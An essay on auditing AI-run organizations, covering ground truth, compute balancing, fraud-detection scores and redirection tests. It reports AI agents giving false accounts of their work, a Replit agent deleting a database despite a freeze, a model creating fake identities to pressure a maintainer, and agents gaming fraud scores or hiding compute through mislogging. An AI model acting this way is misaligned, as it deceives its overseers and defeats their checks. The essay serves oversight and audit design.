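If the logistics company's board asks why the pricing agents are running extra copies for the purchasing agent, the agents themselves will probably supply the answer. To check that answer, the board needs ground truth, meaning a fact established by a source the company doesn't control.

A report is false if its claim is untrue, and unverifiable if nobody can check the claim against independent facts. An unverifiable report may still be true. Suppose the monthly report puts the company's cash at $4 million. If the bank's records show $3 million, the report is false. If the only record anyone can find is an agent's summary of the bank statement, the report is unverifiable.

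### Why the checks tend to go first

In January, a director can check the monthly report against bank statements mailed to her, the hauliers' own invoices, the retailers' own parcel counts, and a warehouse manager's stock count. Over the year, the agents start downloading the bank statements and summarizing them. They also start writing the hauliers' invoices for them, a common practice called self-billing. They replace the retailers' counts with an online portal and the manager's count with cameras. Each change saves money, and the board might happily approve all of them, but by December the company produces every source the director could consult.

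An auditor can list the claims in an organization's report and note which ones she can trace to an outside source. Suppose she could trace 30 of 40 claims in January but only 12 in December. The December report may be completely accurate, but she can no longer check 18 of those claims against an outside source. She can notice this loss before anyone has caught a false statement, and perhaps before there is one. She should ask who ended the 18 checks and why. The reason will often be cost, so the loss is only modest evidence of drift. It matters mainly because the board's other indicators depend on the same records.

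*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. These tools are a sensible response, but if agents also write the summaries the tools display, people will know the agents' work mainly through the agents' own accounts.

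### A dashboard that is accurate but cannot be checked

Suppose the board's dashboard correctly shows that 98% of rural parcels arrived on time. If the agents would have displayed 98% even if the true figure were 80%, the dashboard gives the directors no evidence about which of the two figures is true.

It is reasonable to give some trust to a company with a good record if it built that record while somebody could check it. If the figures matched the retailers' own counts for two years, they are probably right the month after the retailers stop counting, but less certain three years and several software updates later.

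An auditor should mark this dashboard's figure as unverified, rather than call it false or treat it as drift, and try to restore a check, for example by phoning rural customers. If the agents won't give her the phone numbers, that is stronger evidence of drift than the missing check was, although they may have a good privacy reason.

### Restoring ground truth

The standard methods come from auditing human-run companies, and most of them should work well for AI-run organizations too, because facts such as a bank balance don't depend on who runs the company.

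To confirm the organization's cash balance, the auditor writes to the bank at an address she found herself, and the bank replies directly to her. Asking the bank to fill in the balance is better than asking whether $4 million is correct, because a busy clerk may just agree. She should ask customers to reply whether or not they agree. If she asks them to write back only when they disagree, no reply could mean that they agree or that they never opened the letter.

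A physical count should compare the records and the warehouse in both directions. Looking in the warehouse for items picked from the records reveals recorded stock that doesn't exist, and looking in the records for items picked in the warehouse reveals stock, or a whole storage business, that the company never reported.

Surprise samples work best if the auditor chooses them at random after the company has submitted its figures. If 5% of the parcels reported as delivered never arrived, an auditor who calls 60 randomly chosen customers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^60). The calls would also catch a driver who scans a parcel at the address and keeps it, even though the company's own records would list it as delivered. Statistical fraud scores don't replace these checks, because they are calculated from the company's own accounts.

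### Balancing computing hours

Nuclear inspectors use another method, which doesn't require them to find the missing item. They add what a plant had at the start of a period to what it received, then subtract what it shipped out and what it has left. Anything left over is "material unaccounted for". Computing is simpler in one respect, because nobody can store an unused hour:

unexplained hours = hours bought − hours logged to authorized jobs − idle hours

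Suppose an organization bought 1,000,000 computing hours last month, logged 940,000 to authorized jobs and left 40,000 idle. That leaves 20,000 hours, or 2% of the total, unexplained. If the meters have an error of 1%, or 10,000 hours, the gap is twice that.

How worrying this gap is depends on what the 1% means. If the meters are never off by more than 1% overall, metering error can't explain at least 10,000 of the hours. If 1% is a standard deviation, the usual size of a random error, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one month in 44, and an honest organization would have roughly a one in four chance of at least one such month in a year. If the hours bought, logged and idle each have an independent 1% error, the combined error is about 13,700 hours, and the chance of such a gap in a given month rises to about 7%.

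Repeating the balance helps distinguish a gap from random error. If the same gap appears every month for a year, it adds up to 240,000 hours, while random errors of 10,000 hours a month add up to only about 35,000 because they partly cancel. Repetition doesn't help with a meter that always reads 1% too low, because its error also grows, to 120,000 hours, and the gap remains only twice as large.

Discrepancies between reports and independent measurements can also persist for innocent reasons. For example, computing jobs that crash may never be logged. In the 1990s, about 70 kilograms of plutonium missing from the accounts of a Japanese fuel plant turned out to be stuck in the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so even a small percentage error at a large plant can be too big to rule out a serious theft. The same is true of small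 percentage errors in a large AI laboratory's records of computing use.

For the balance to be independent, the figure for hours bought should come from the supplier's invoices, and the figure for hours used from meters the agents can't edit. Even then, agents could hide the 20,000-hour gap by logging those hours to an authorized job that didn't need them, so the auditor also has to examine a sample of jobs. The logging scheme that Dean and Larsen propose would help, since each entry also records the type of chip, the model and the data. But even the 6% error they hope for would be 60,000 hours here, three times the gap.

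### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

A confirmation can look independent and still come from the organization. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, that trustees supposedly held for it in Asian banks. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said Wirecard wasn't their customer and the account documents were fake. Wirecard then admitted the money probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

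Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved the company's accounts for years. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY hadn't asked a Singapore bank directly about the large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Wirecard had chosen the trustee and relayed its statements, so this evidence was less independent than it appeared. A direct question to the bank would probably have exposed the problem much earlier.

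Wirecard was a fraud by humans, so it is only an analogy for drift in an AI-run organization. The weakness it exposed in audit confirmations may be worse there, because agents can produce convincing statements and letters with almost no effort. An auditor should ask who chose each confirmer, who supplied the confirmer's address, and whether the reply passed through the organization's systems.

### False reports by AI agents

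AI agents have already given false accounts of their work in ordinary business settings. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs described in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also reported a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and later wrote notes about a fictitious meeting with Anthropic's security staff.

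In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff wrote in *Wired* about a startup he had staffed with AI agents. The agent serving as chief technology officer told him that user testing had finished and that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, but nobody had done any testing. The agents' statements also went into their memory files, so once an agent had mentioned the tests, its memory recorded them as having happened. An auditor who checked the agent's report against its memory would have found no discrepancy.

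In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database, then told him he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and restored it. Lemkin also reported that the agent had invented data and misreported test results.

An auditor could call any of these reports deceptive only with evidence that the agent had the correct information and that the false claim helped it hide or gain something. The imaginary payment account looks like a simple mistake, because it cost the shop money. Ratliff's agent probably produced the kind of update a technology chief would give. The Replit case is harder to classify. False test results can hide bad work, but the claim about restoring the database could easily have been a guess. The agent's statement to Lemkin that it had "panicked" is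 weak evidence, because models' explanations of their own conduct are often unreliable.

If an agent's false reports nearly always make its work look better, they are unlikely to be random mistakes. The agent may not intend to deceive, since training that rewards work for looking finished could also cause this pattern, but the board would be misinformed either way.

These projects were small and used models that are now old, but they show that agents can produce false reports through ordinary malfunction, so one false report is weak evidence of drift. Lemkin discovered a false report by trying to restore the database, and Ratliff recognized one because he knew his company had no testers.

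### Anthropic's research automation index

Anthropic's index of how far AI has automated its research is a much more careful report, but it too relies heavily on the organization's own sources. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model research and development. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

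The research group Epoch AI proposed the scale, which has six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. The levels in between cover assistance, collaboration and AI-led work. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. As with the other automation measures, a high score isn't evidence of drift. An independent check would need to let someone outside Anthropic tell if the 26% figure were wrong.

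Claude could overrate its own contribution, or underrate it because the documents leave out work that agents did without discussion. If the same bias affected both months, the rise from below 1% would still be mostly real. But the comparison is weaker if agents wrote more of the records in August, or if the rating method changed. People outside Anthropic could rate 100 randomly chosen categories from the 378 most detailed ones after talking to the staff who do that work, then compare their ratings with Claude's.

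Anthropic also uses Claude as a judge for its figure of 76% success on the most open-ended coding tasks. A session counts as successful if Claude decides that the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

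### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator with enough access could fill some of this gap. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

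METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

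METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and indicate where its findings depended on them.

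Whether a claim can be verified therefore depends on who is checking. METR could compare its conclusion with the hidden evidence, but the public can only decide how much to trust METR. This is still much better than having only the company's word, as one disagreement over wording shows. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put its research speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't clearly false, but only someone who had read the private version could have seen what it left out.

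METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so its figures for them came from Anthropic's records. In the logistics company, this would be like reading the stock list and interviewing the warehouse staff without counting the boxes. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. The 6% share for safety research that Anthropic published in September therefore lacks the most useful outside check.

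Before the assessment, Gyges (2026) questioned whether METR could check Anthropic at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged some of this, disclosing that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access for criticizing redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard of independence under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

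The concern about authority seems right, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

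External reviews also vary a lot in how much evidence they use. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers working this way can find bad arguments, but they have no independent facts to check the premises against.

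Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, so evaluators often have to offer a judgment instead. Better access wouldn't solve this problem. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. A body with legal power to read confidential evidence could avoid part of this conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

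### Checkers that share the organization's errors

Most overseers can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so they will probably use AI to check it. If the checker runs on the same model as the agents, it may make the same mistakes.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims in an organization's reports are false. A checker that misses 20% of them lets 20 through. A checker built on the model that wrote the reports might miss 20% of the errors that other people or models make but 80% of the errors its own model tends to make, so it would let 80 through. A second copy of that checker might hardly help, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

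Using a different company's model should reduce the problem, though perhaps not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

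At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews every change. Anthropic reports that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But it attributes the buggy code to its engineers, so the figure mainly measures how well Claude finds human mistakes. Measuring how well Claude reviews its own code would require a set of Claude's mistakes that people discovered some other way, such as through a crash or a customer complaint.

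Human checkers don't have these shared blind spots, but agents can imitate humans. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. If the logistics company's agents supplied a list of satisfied customers, the auditor would do better to ignore it and knock on doors along the rural routes.

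## What fraud detection offers and where it fails to transfer

An auditor can't check everything, so she needs a way to choose which companies and claims to examine. Accountants have studied this problem for decades because a company's managers control the records investors use to judge them. Accountants look for red flags, which are patterns in a company's books or its managers' behavior that are more common where somebody is cheating. A board whose AI agents write its monthly report is in much the same position as those investors. But the research concerns human-run companies and mostly deliberate deception, so it applies to drift only by analogy.

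### The fraud triangle

Fraud detection usually starts from the fraud triangle, which grew out of criminologist Donald Cressey's 1953 study of imprisoned embezzlers. In this model, people commit fraud when they are under pressure (such as a debt they can't admit to), have an opportunity to take money unnoticed, and can rationalize taking it, perhaps by telling themselves they are only borrowing.

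Opportunity transfers best to AI-run organizations. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. More than half of the frauds occurred because controls were missing or somebody overrode them. A standard control is to have different people order goods, receive them and pay for them. If the logistics company gives all three jobs to agents that share a model and a set of passwords, it loses most of this protection, even if its organization chart still shows three roles.

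Pressure to meet targets can affect AI agents as well as employees, though personal pressures such as gambling debts do not. Among the behavioral red flags that ACFE tracks, excessive pressure from within the organization was associated with the highest median loss, at $532,000. A board might create such pressure by telling its purchasing agents to cut fuel costs by 15% and also keep two suppliers, when only a single-supplier discount can deliver the 15%. The board could have found this conflict by comparing its own orders.

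Rationalization transfers worst. A thief who needs an excuse may hesitate or confess, but nothing suggests that an agent needs one.

Many behavioral signs disappear too. In the survey, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one red flag, and one of those linked to larger losses was refusing to take vacations, presumably because a stand-in might see the books. A company can imitate the check that a vacation provides by replacing its AI purchasing agent for two weeks with one built on another company's model. The stand-in might find a contract that nobody had mentioned to the board.

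### The M-score

Accountants have also tried to detect fraud from the accounts alone. The best-known formula is the M-score, which Beneish, in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999), fitted to companies that had manipulated their earnings. It combines eight ratios:

*M* = −4.840 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

A score above −1.78 marks the company as a likely manipulator. All the ratios except TATA compare one year with another and equal 1 if nothing has changed.

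In an invented example, the logistics company's sales rise from $100 million to $130 million in its first full year under AI agents. Its new customers take longer to pay, so unpaid invoices rise from $10 million to $15.6 million. The company buys a long-term software license, which it records as an asset, and cuts its office staff. Its profit is $3 million higher than the cash its operations brought in, and its total assets are $60 million.

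| Ratio | Calculation | What a high value may mean | Value here | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI, days' sales in receivables | Unpaid invoices ÷ sales, this year ÷ last year | Some sales may not be real | 0.12 ÷ 0.10 = 1.20 | 1.104 |
| GMI, gross margin | Gross margin last year ÷ this year | Margins are falling, which is a motive to cheat | 1.00 | 0.528 |
| AQI, asset quality | Share of assets that are neither short-term nor physical, this year ÷ last year | The company records costs as assets | 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.50 | 0.606 |
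| SGI, sales growth | Sales this year ÷ last year | Managers feel pressure to keep growing | 1.30 | 1.160 |
| DEPI, depreciation | Depreciation rate last year ÷ this year | Slower write-downs are raising profit | 1.00 | 0.115 |
| SGAI, overheads | Overheads ÷ sales, this year ÷ last year | Overheads are growing faster than sales | 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.80 | −0.138 |
| TATA, total accruals | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | Profit has little cash behind it | 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05 | 0.234 |
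| LVGI, leverage | Liabilities ÷ assets, this year ÷ last year | The company is borrowing more | 1.00 | −0.327 |

The last column adds up to 3.28, and subtracting 4.84 gives a score of −1.56, which is above the cut-off. Yet every change in the example could have an honest explanation. With flat sales and the same other ratios, the score would have been −1.83, below the cut-off, so the score partly reflects growth.

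It could also miss the change that matters most to the board. If the agents break the two-supplier rule and fuel gets cheaper as a result, the gross margin rises, GMI falls below 1, and the score improves.

The original model identified about half of the manipulators before the public found out. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, puts its overall accuracy at around 83%. Since nearly all companies are honest, this implies that it wrongly flags about 17% of honest ones. Wirecard's 2017 accounts score −1.16, a clear warning well before it collapsed in 2020. But the model missed the US telecom company WorldCom in 2001 and the British contractor Carillion in 2016, which scored −2.65 and −2.11. A cut-off of −2.2 would have caught Carillion, but *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied that cut-off to 25,468 Greek companies,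 and a third of them exceeded it.

Beneish and a colleague also compared the costs and benefits of seven fraud models, including the M-score, and found that false alarms made all of them too costly for auditors. But investors gained from using the M-score, and several models were worthwhile for regulators, who can limit how many companies they investigate. A board with only one company to check is probably closer to the regulators' position, since a false alarm may take no more than a few days of an auditor's time.

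### The F-score and Benford's law

*Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) presents a later alternative, the F-score. This is the estimated probability that a company has misstated its accounts, divided by the average for all companies. Enron scored 2.76 for 2000, so its estimated risk was nearly three times the average. With a cut-off of 1, the F-score catches 68.6% of misstatements but also flags 36.3% of the other accounts. Raising the cut-off to 2.45 reduces these figures to 18.8% and 5%.

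One version of the F-score rises when a company's staff shrinks relative to its assets, partly because this can mean that some of the assets exist only on paper. Automation also shrinks staff relative to assets. If the logistics company cut its staff by 80% while its assets grew by 20%, the difference between the two changes would be −100%, or −1. This difference has a weight of −0.150 in the model, so the estimated odds of misstatement would rise by about 16% (*e*^0.15 ≈ 1.16). The effect is small, and the staff measure dropped out of the model when the researchers restricted it to companies with stock-price data. Still, the example shows that automation alone can raise a fraud score fitted to human-run companies.

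In many natural collections of numbers, the share that start with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and made-up figures often don't follow it. In *Financial statement errors*, Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015) measured how far a company's accounts depart from the pattern, and Columbia Business School presented their method as a quicker way for regulators and investors to spot irregularities.

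Later tests were less encouraging. In *Compared to What?* (2022), Walker found that the measure predicted misstatements less well than the F-score, or even a simple check for fast sales growth. *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* found that checking digits fails unless more than about 10% of the data are suspicious. Digit checks can also raise false alarms, and Cleary and Thibodeau (2005) warn auditors about the consequences in *Applying Digital Analysis Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraud*.

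Machine learning hasn't clearly solved these problems either. One widely noticed model reportedly beat an older formula by 70%, but *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker, 2021) found that some fraudulent companies were in both the model's training data and its test data, which made it look better than it was. *Using machine learning to detect misstatements* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues) found that accounting figures alone don't detect misstatements well.

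### How frauds come to light

Most detection depends on people. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors sent about a third. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, but frauds in financial statements lasted 24. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees, perhaps because owners and executives have more control over the records. Frauds lasted 11 months at organizations with a hotline or similar channel for tips and 17 months at those without one, although organizations with hotlines may also be better run in other ways.

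Employee tips therefore exposed roughly 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), and an AI-run organization loses most of the employees who could give such tips. The logistics company still has human warehouse staff and hauliers, who might notice strangers storing goods at night but would never see a fuel contract. The agents also decide whom to hire, so a haulier may worry that complaining will lose them work.

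AI agents might report each other, but other agents may ignore the reports, as happened in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. A company could give every agent a direct channel to the board that the other agents can't read or edit. This seems worth trying, though agents that share a model may all overlook the same problem, and the board would soon stop reading the reports if it received hundreds of trivial ones a day.

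Surveys of fraud cases also leave out undetected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many there are by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large US public companies had been Andersen's clients. After the Enron scandal, they had new auditors, and investors and journalists were looking for similar frauds. The researchers compared how often frauds that had begun before the scandal came to light at former Andersen clients and at other companies.

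Suppose that 3% of the former clients were caught committing fraud, compared with 1% of the other companies (these numbers are invented). If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny uncovered all of it among the former clients, normal oversight would find one fraud in three. Since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds, the true share would be below one in three.

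The best estimate from the real data is that 33% of frauds are detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This implies that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" is a loose term here, because the companies settled these cases and no court established intent. The estimate also depends on Andersen's clients having been no more prone to fraud than other companies, and Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that support this. Their estimate of the share detected ranges from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of misconduct.

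If employee tips disappeared and nothing replaced them, the share of frauds found might fall from 33% to about 25% (0.33 × 0.76). This estimate is very rough, because the two studies cover different kinds of fraud and some frauds would come to light later in other ways. But even human-run companies, with thousands of potential whistleblowers, seem to hide most frauds.

### Red flags that carry over

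Several of the accountants' ideas don't depend on human motives, such as comparing financial records with physical ones. Research reviewed by Dechow and colleagues found that financial and nonfinancial measures grew at significantly different rates in companies that had misstated their accounts. If the logistics company reports 30% more delivery revenue but its hauliers drove only 4% further, somebody should find out why. The company may have raised its prices or won customers closer to its warehouses. Headcount is a poor measure for this comparison in an AI-run organization, because sales can grow while staff numbers fall.

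Dealings with related parties also deserve attention. Some of the companies that Dechow and colleagues studied had inflated their sales by selling to businesses connected to them, and ACFE lists unusual closeness to a vendor or customer among the most costly red flags. Two companies are usually considered related because of a shared owner or a relative. For AI-run companies, the definition should probably also include a shared operator or shared agents. If one software vendor's agents both buy the logistics company's fuel and run its fuel supplier, the price may not result from real bargaining, even though the companies have different owners.

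Accounts can also be suspiciously smooth. Suppose the company delivers 1,000 rural parcels a month and gets 98% of them there on time. Chance would typically move the monthly figure by about 0.4 percentage points, since √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0044. If each parcel's delay is independent, the chance that the figure stays between 97.9% and 98.1% for twelve months is below one in a million. With human managers, an auditor might suspect that somebody was adjusting the numbers. But agents could produce the same pattern honestly by tracking the target every hour and speeding up deliveries whenever they fell behind. Smoothness is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation in an AI-run organization, and the auditor should check a sample of the actual deliveries.

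### Why the scores don't transfer

Fraud scores are fitted to human schemes, in which managers typically inflate profits to please investors or raise money. An organization can drift while its accounts are accurate, so there is no reason to expect a fraud score to rise when agents stop serving rural customers or start a storage business without permission.

Developing a new score for drift would require known cases. Dechow and colleagues had 494 misstatements to compare with about 133,000 other annual accounts, and their formula still wrongly flags over a third of those others. There is no sample of confirmed cases of drift in AI-run organizations. Researchers could create some by running simulated companies and deliberately making a few of them drift, but these cases may be easier to recognize than real ones.

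The Andersen method might transfer better than any of the scores. If a regulator closely audited a random fifth of AI-run companies, it could compare the drift it found there with what normal oversight found in the rest. The regulator wouldn't need to know in advance what drift looks like in the accounts, but it would need many such companies and auditors who can recognize drift.

A capable AI system could also learn to pass these tests. The M-score formula is public, and agents could calculate the score before they close the books. In the example above, they could sell $3 million of unpaid invoices to a bank just before the end of the year. If we ignore the bank's fee, profit would then equal cash from operations, unpaid invoices would fall to $12.6 million, and the score would drop from −1.56 to about −2.00. The score would no longer raise an alarm, although the business hasn't changed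 and the sale may be legal. Benford's law is even easier to satisfy, because software can invent amounts whose first digits follow the expected distribution.

Human managers can also adjust the accounts to lower a fraud score, but agents can try thousands of versions with almost no effort, and they don't need to intend any deception. If the board rewards them for a low score, they may find that selling invoices in December lowers it. The board can make this harder by choosing some of its tests at random and not telling the agents which ones it will use.

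### The advantage of better logs

The best counterargument is that AI-run organizations can keep far better records than human ones. Fraudsters can make agreements over lunch, and investigators may never learn what they said. A company can log every message between its agents, every document they open and every payment they make. Software can then check all of it continuously instead of waiting for somebody to complain. In the ACFE survey, frauds that automated monitoring caught had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. (Monitoring caught far fewer of them, however, and perhaps mostly the simpler ones.)

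Good logs could make up for some of the lost tips, but a whistleblower also recognizes that something is wrong and often knows where to look. A log of a million purchases contains the switch to a single fuel supplier, but somebody has to know about the two-supplier rule and search for violations. The agents also mustn't be able to edit the log. In 28% of the frauds in the survey, somebody had created false electronic files, and in 28% somebody had altered real ones.

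Logs may be most useful after somebody confirms the first cases of drift. Auditors could then check those companies' records to see which signs appeared first, and whether the same signs appeared at companies that hadn't drifted. That would begin to provide the missing sample, but only if companies keep their agents' messages for years. Deleting them after 30 days would save a company a small amount on storage but leave auditors with little more than its accounts.

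## Testing whether the organization changes course when told to

Accounts and logs show what an organization did under the orders it already had. A board can also run a redirection test, in which it gives a new order and measures what changes.

Suppose the logistics company's directors discover the storage business the agents run at night and order them to halve it. Four measurements describe the response. Delay is the time before anything really changes. Size is the share of the ordered change that happens. Persistence is how much of the change remains months later, when the directors' attention is elsewhere. Displacement is whether the activity has reappeared somewhere else, perhaps in a yard the agents have leased.

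Agents' replies to an order don't show whether the organization has followed it. An agent can say it will wind the business down and then keep renting out space, without necessarily lying.

Obedience isn't always good. If the board told the agents to withhold money owed to hauliers, the agents would be right to refuse. Test orders should therefore be lawful and harmless, and come from somebody entitled to give them under the baseline. An agent that refuses openly also leaves the board able to respond, unlike one that agrees and then does nothing.

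Most other indicators require an auditor to watch an organization and guess at causes. Directors may veto less because the agents improved or because the directors stopped reading, and spending may rise because of demand. In a redirection test, the board chooses the order and its date. If it also flips a coin to decide which division gets the order, any later difference between the divisions must come from the order or from chance. The test also comes close to checking Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, under which a system's behavior should change when the relevant people's reasons change.

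An organization can pass this test and still have drifted. For example, agents that moved all of a company's fuel orders to one supplier might bring back the second supplier within a day of being told to. That company has drifted, but its board can still correct it. The board has a much bigger problem if the agents ignore a clear and feasible instruction.

### How US agencies responded to new leaders

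In a 1991 study of seven US federal agencies, the political scientists B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman examined how the agencies' output changed when their leaders, budgets or laws changed. Their 1992 paper, *What Do We Do with Applied Research?*, explains the method using the case of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which licensed trucking firms.

The researchers used a freedom-of-information request to get the number of operating certificates the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) issued each month from January 1980 to October 1990. After a July 1980 law made it easier to enter the trucking industry, the number jumped from about 1,000 a month to between 2,000 and 6,000, an increase they put at about 300%. In June 1981, President Reagan appointed a new chairman, Reese Taylor, who reportedly had close ties to a union that opposed deregulation. The number fell by 28% in the next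 month and eventually settled 66% lower.

Taylor argued that fewer trucking firms were applying because only so many could make a profit. Congressional committees held hearings for five years without finding out whether this was true. Waterman and Wood reasoned that a crowded market would have produced a gradual decline starting some time after the law, but the drop was abrupt and coincided with the appointment. They also considered and rejected a budget cut and a sudden economic shock as explanations.

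In the model, each month's further fall was 0.76 times the previous month's on a logarithmic scale, so about 92% of the total change took nine months to arrive (1 − 0.76^9 ≈ 0.92). The number never returned to its earlier level in the data.

This is good evidence that the new chairman changed what the agency did, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomized test, because a US recession began in July 1981 and may explain some of the change. The case also shows why an auditor has to ask whose orders an organization is following. The ICC responded quickly to its chairman, and in doing so moved away from what Congress had intended.

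Other studies have also found that leaders can redirect agencies, though not all equally. Lewis (2011), in *Presidential Appointments and Personnel*, reviews research in which replacing an appointee changed the number of lawsuits, enforcement actions and certificates. Some agencies respond less because the law shields them from the president, or because their staff follow professional norms or know far more than the appointee. According to PA Times, Wood and Waterman found that agencies with centralized decision-making responded more to their appointed heads.

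An agency can even move in the opposite direction from the one ordered. Reagan wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reduce its clean-air enforcement. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of student notes on Wood's 1988 study, enforcement rose when Reagan took office, stayed high for months under the new leadership, and fell only when the budget cuts arrived. Annual figures had made the EPA look very responsive because the early resistance showed only in the monthly figures. Software agents act much faster than an agency, so their board would need weekly or even daily figures.

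*Working, Shirking and Sabotage* (Brehm and Gates, 1997) uses computer simulations, surveys, observation and administrative records to examine whether officials carry out a policy, put little effort into it, or work against it. According to a review quoted by the publisher, the book portrays officials as committed and hard-working. If officials work hard mainly because they believe in the job, their boss learns little from ordering work they would have done anyway. The same applies to AI agents, so an order that conflicts with their sales targets is a better test than one that helps meet them.

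These categories also help in interpreting a test. Making 100% of the ordered change is working, making much less may be shirking, and moving in the opposite direction, as the EPA did at first, may be sabotage. But the labels describe human motives, and an AI agent that does half of what the board ordered may have misread the order. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, warn that treating an agency as a unified whole hides its internal conflicts. If one division obeys completely and another does nothing, the company's average response is 50%, which describes neither division.

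### A test with two divisions

Suppose the logistics company has a northern and a southern division of equal size, and each spends 50% of its budget on same-day delivery. The board thinks this is too much. It picks the northern division by coin flip and orders it to cut the share to 30% within three months. The southern division gets no order. After three months, hauliers' invoices show that the share has fallen to 38% in the north and 47% in the south.

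effect of the order = (50 − 38) − (50 − 47) = 12 − 3 = 9 points

response = 9 ÷ 20 = 45%

The south's fall of 3 points, perhaps caused by customers losing interest in same-day delivery, is an estimate of what would have happened in the north without the order.

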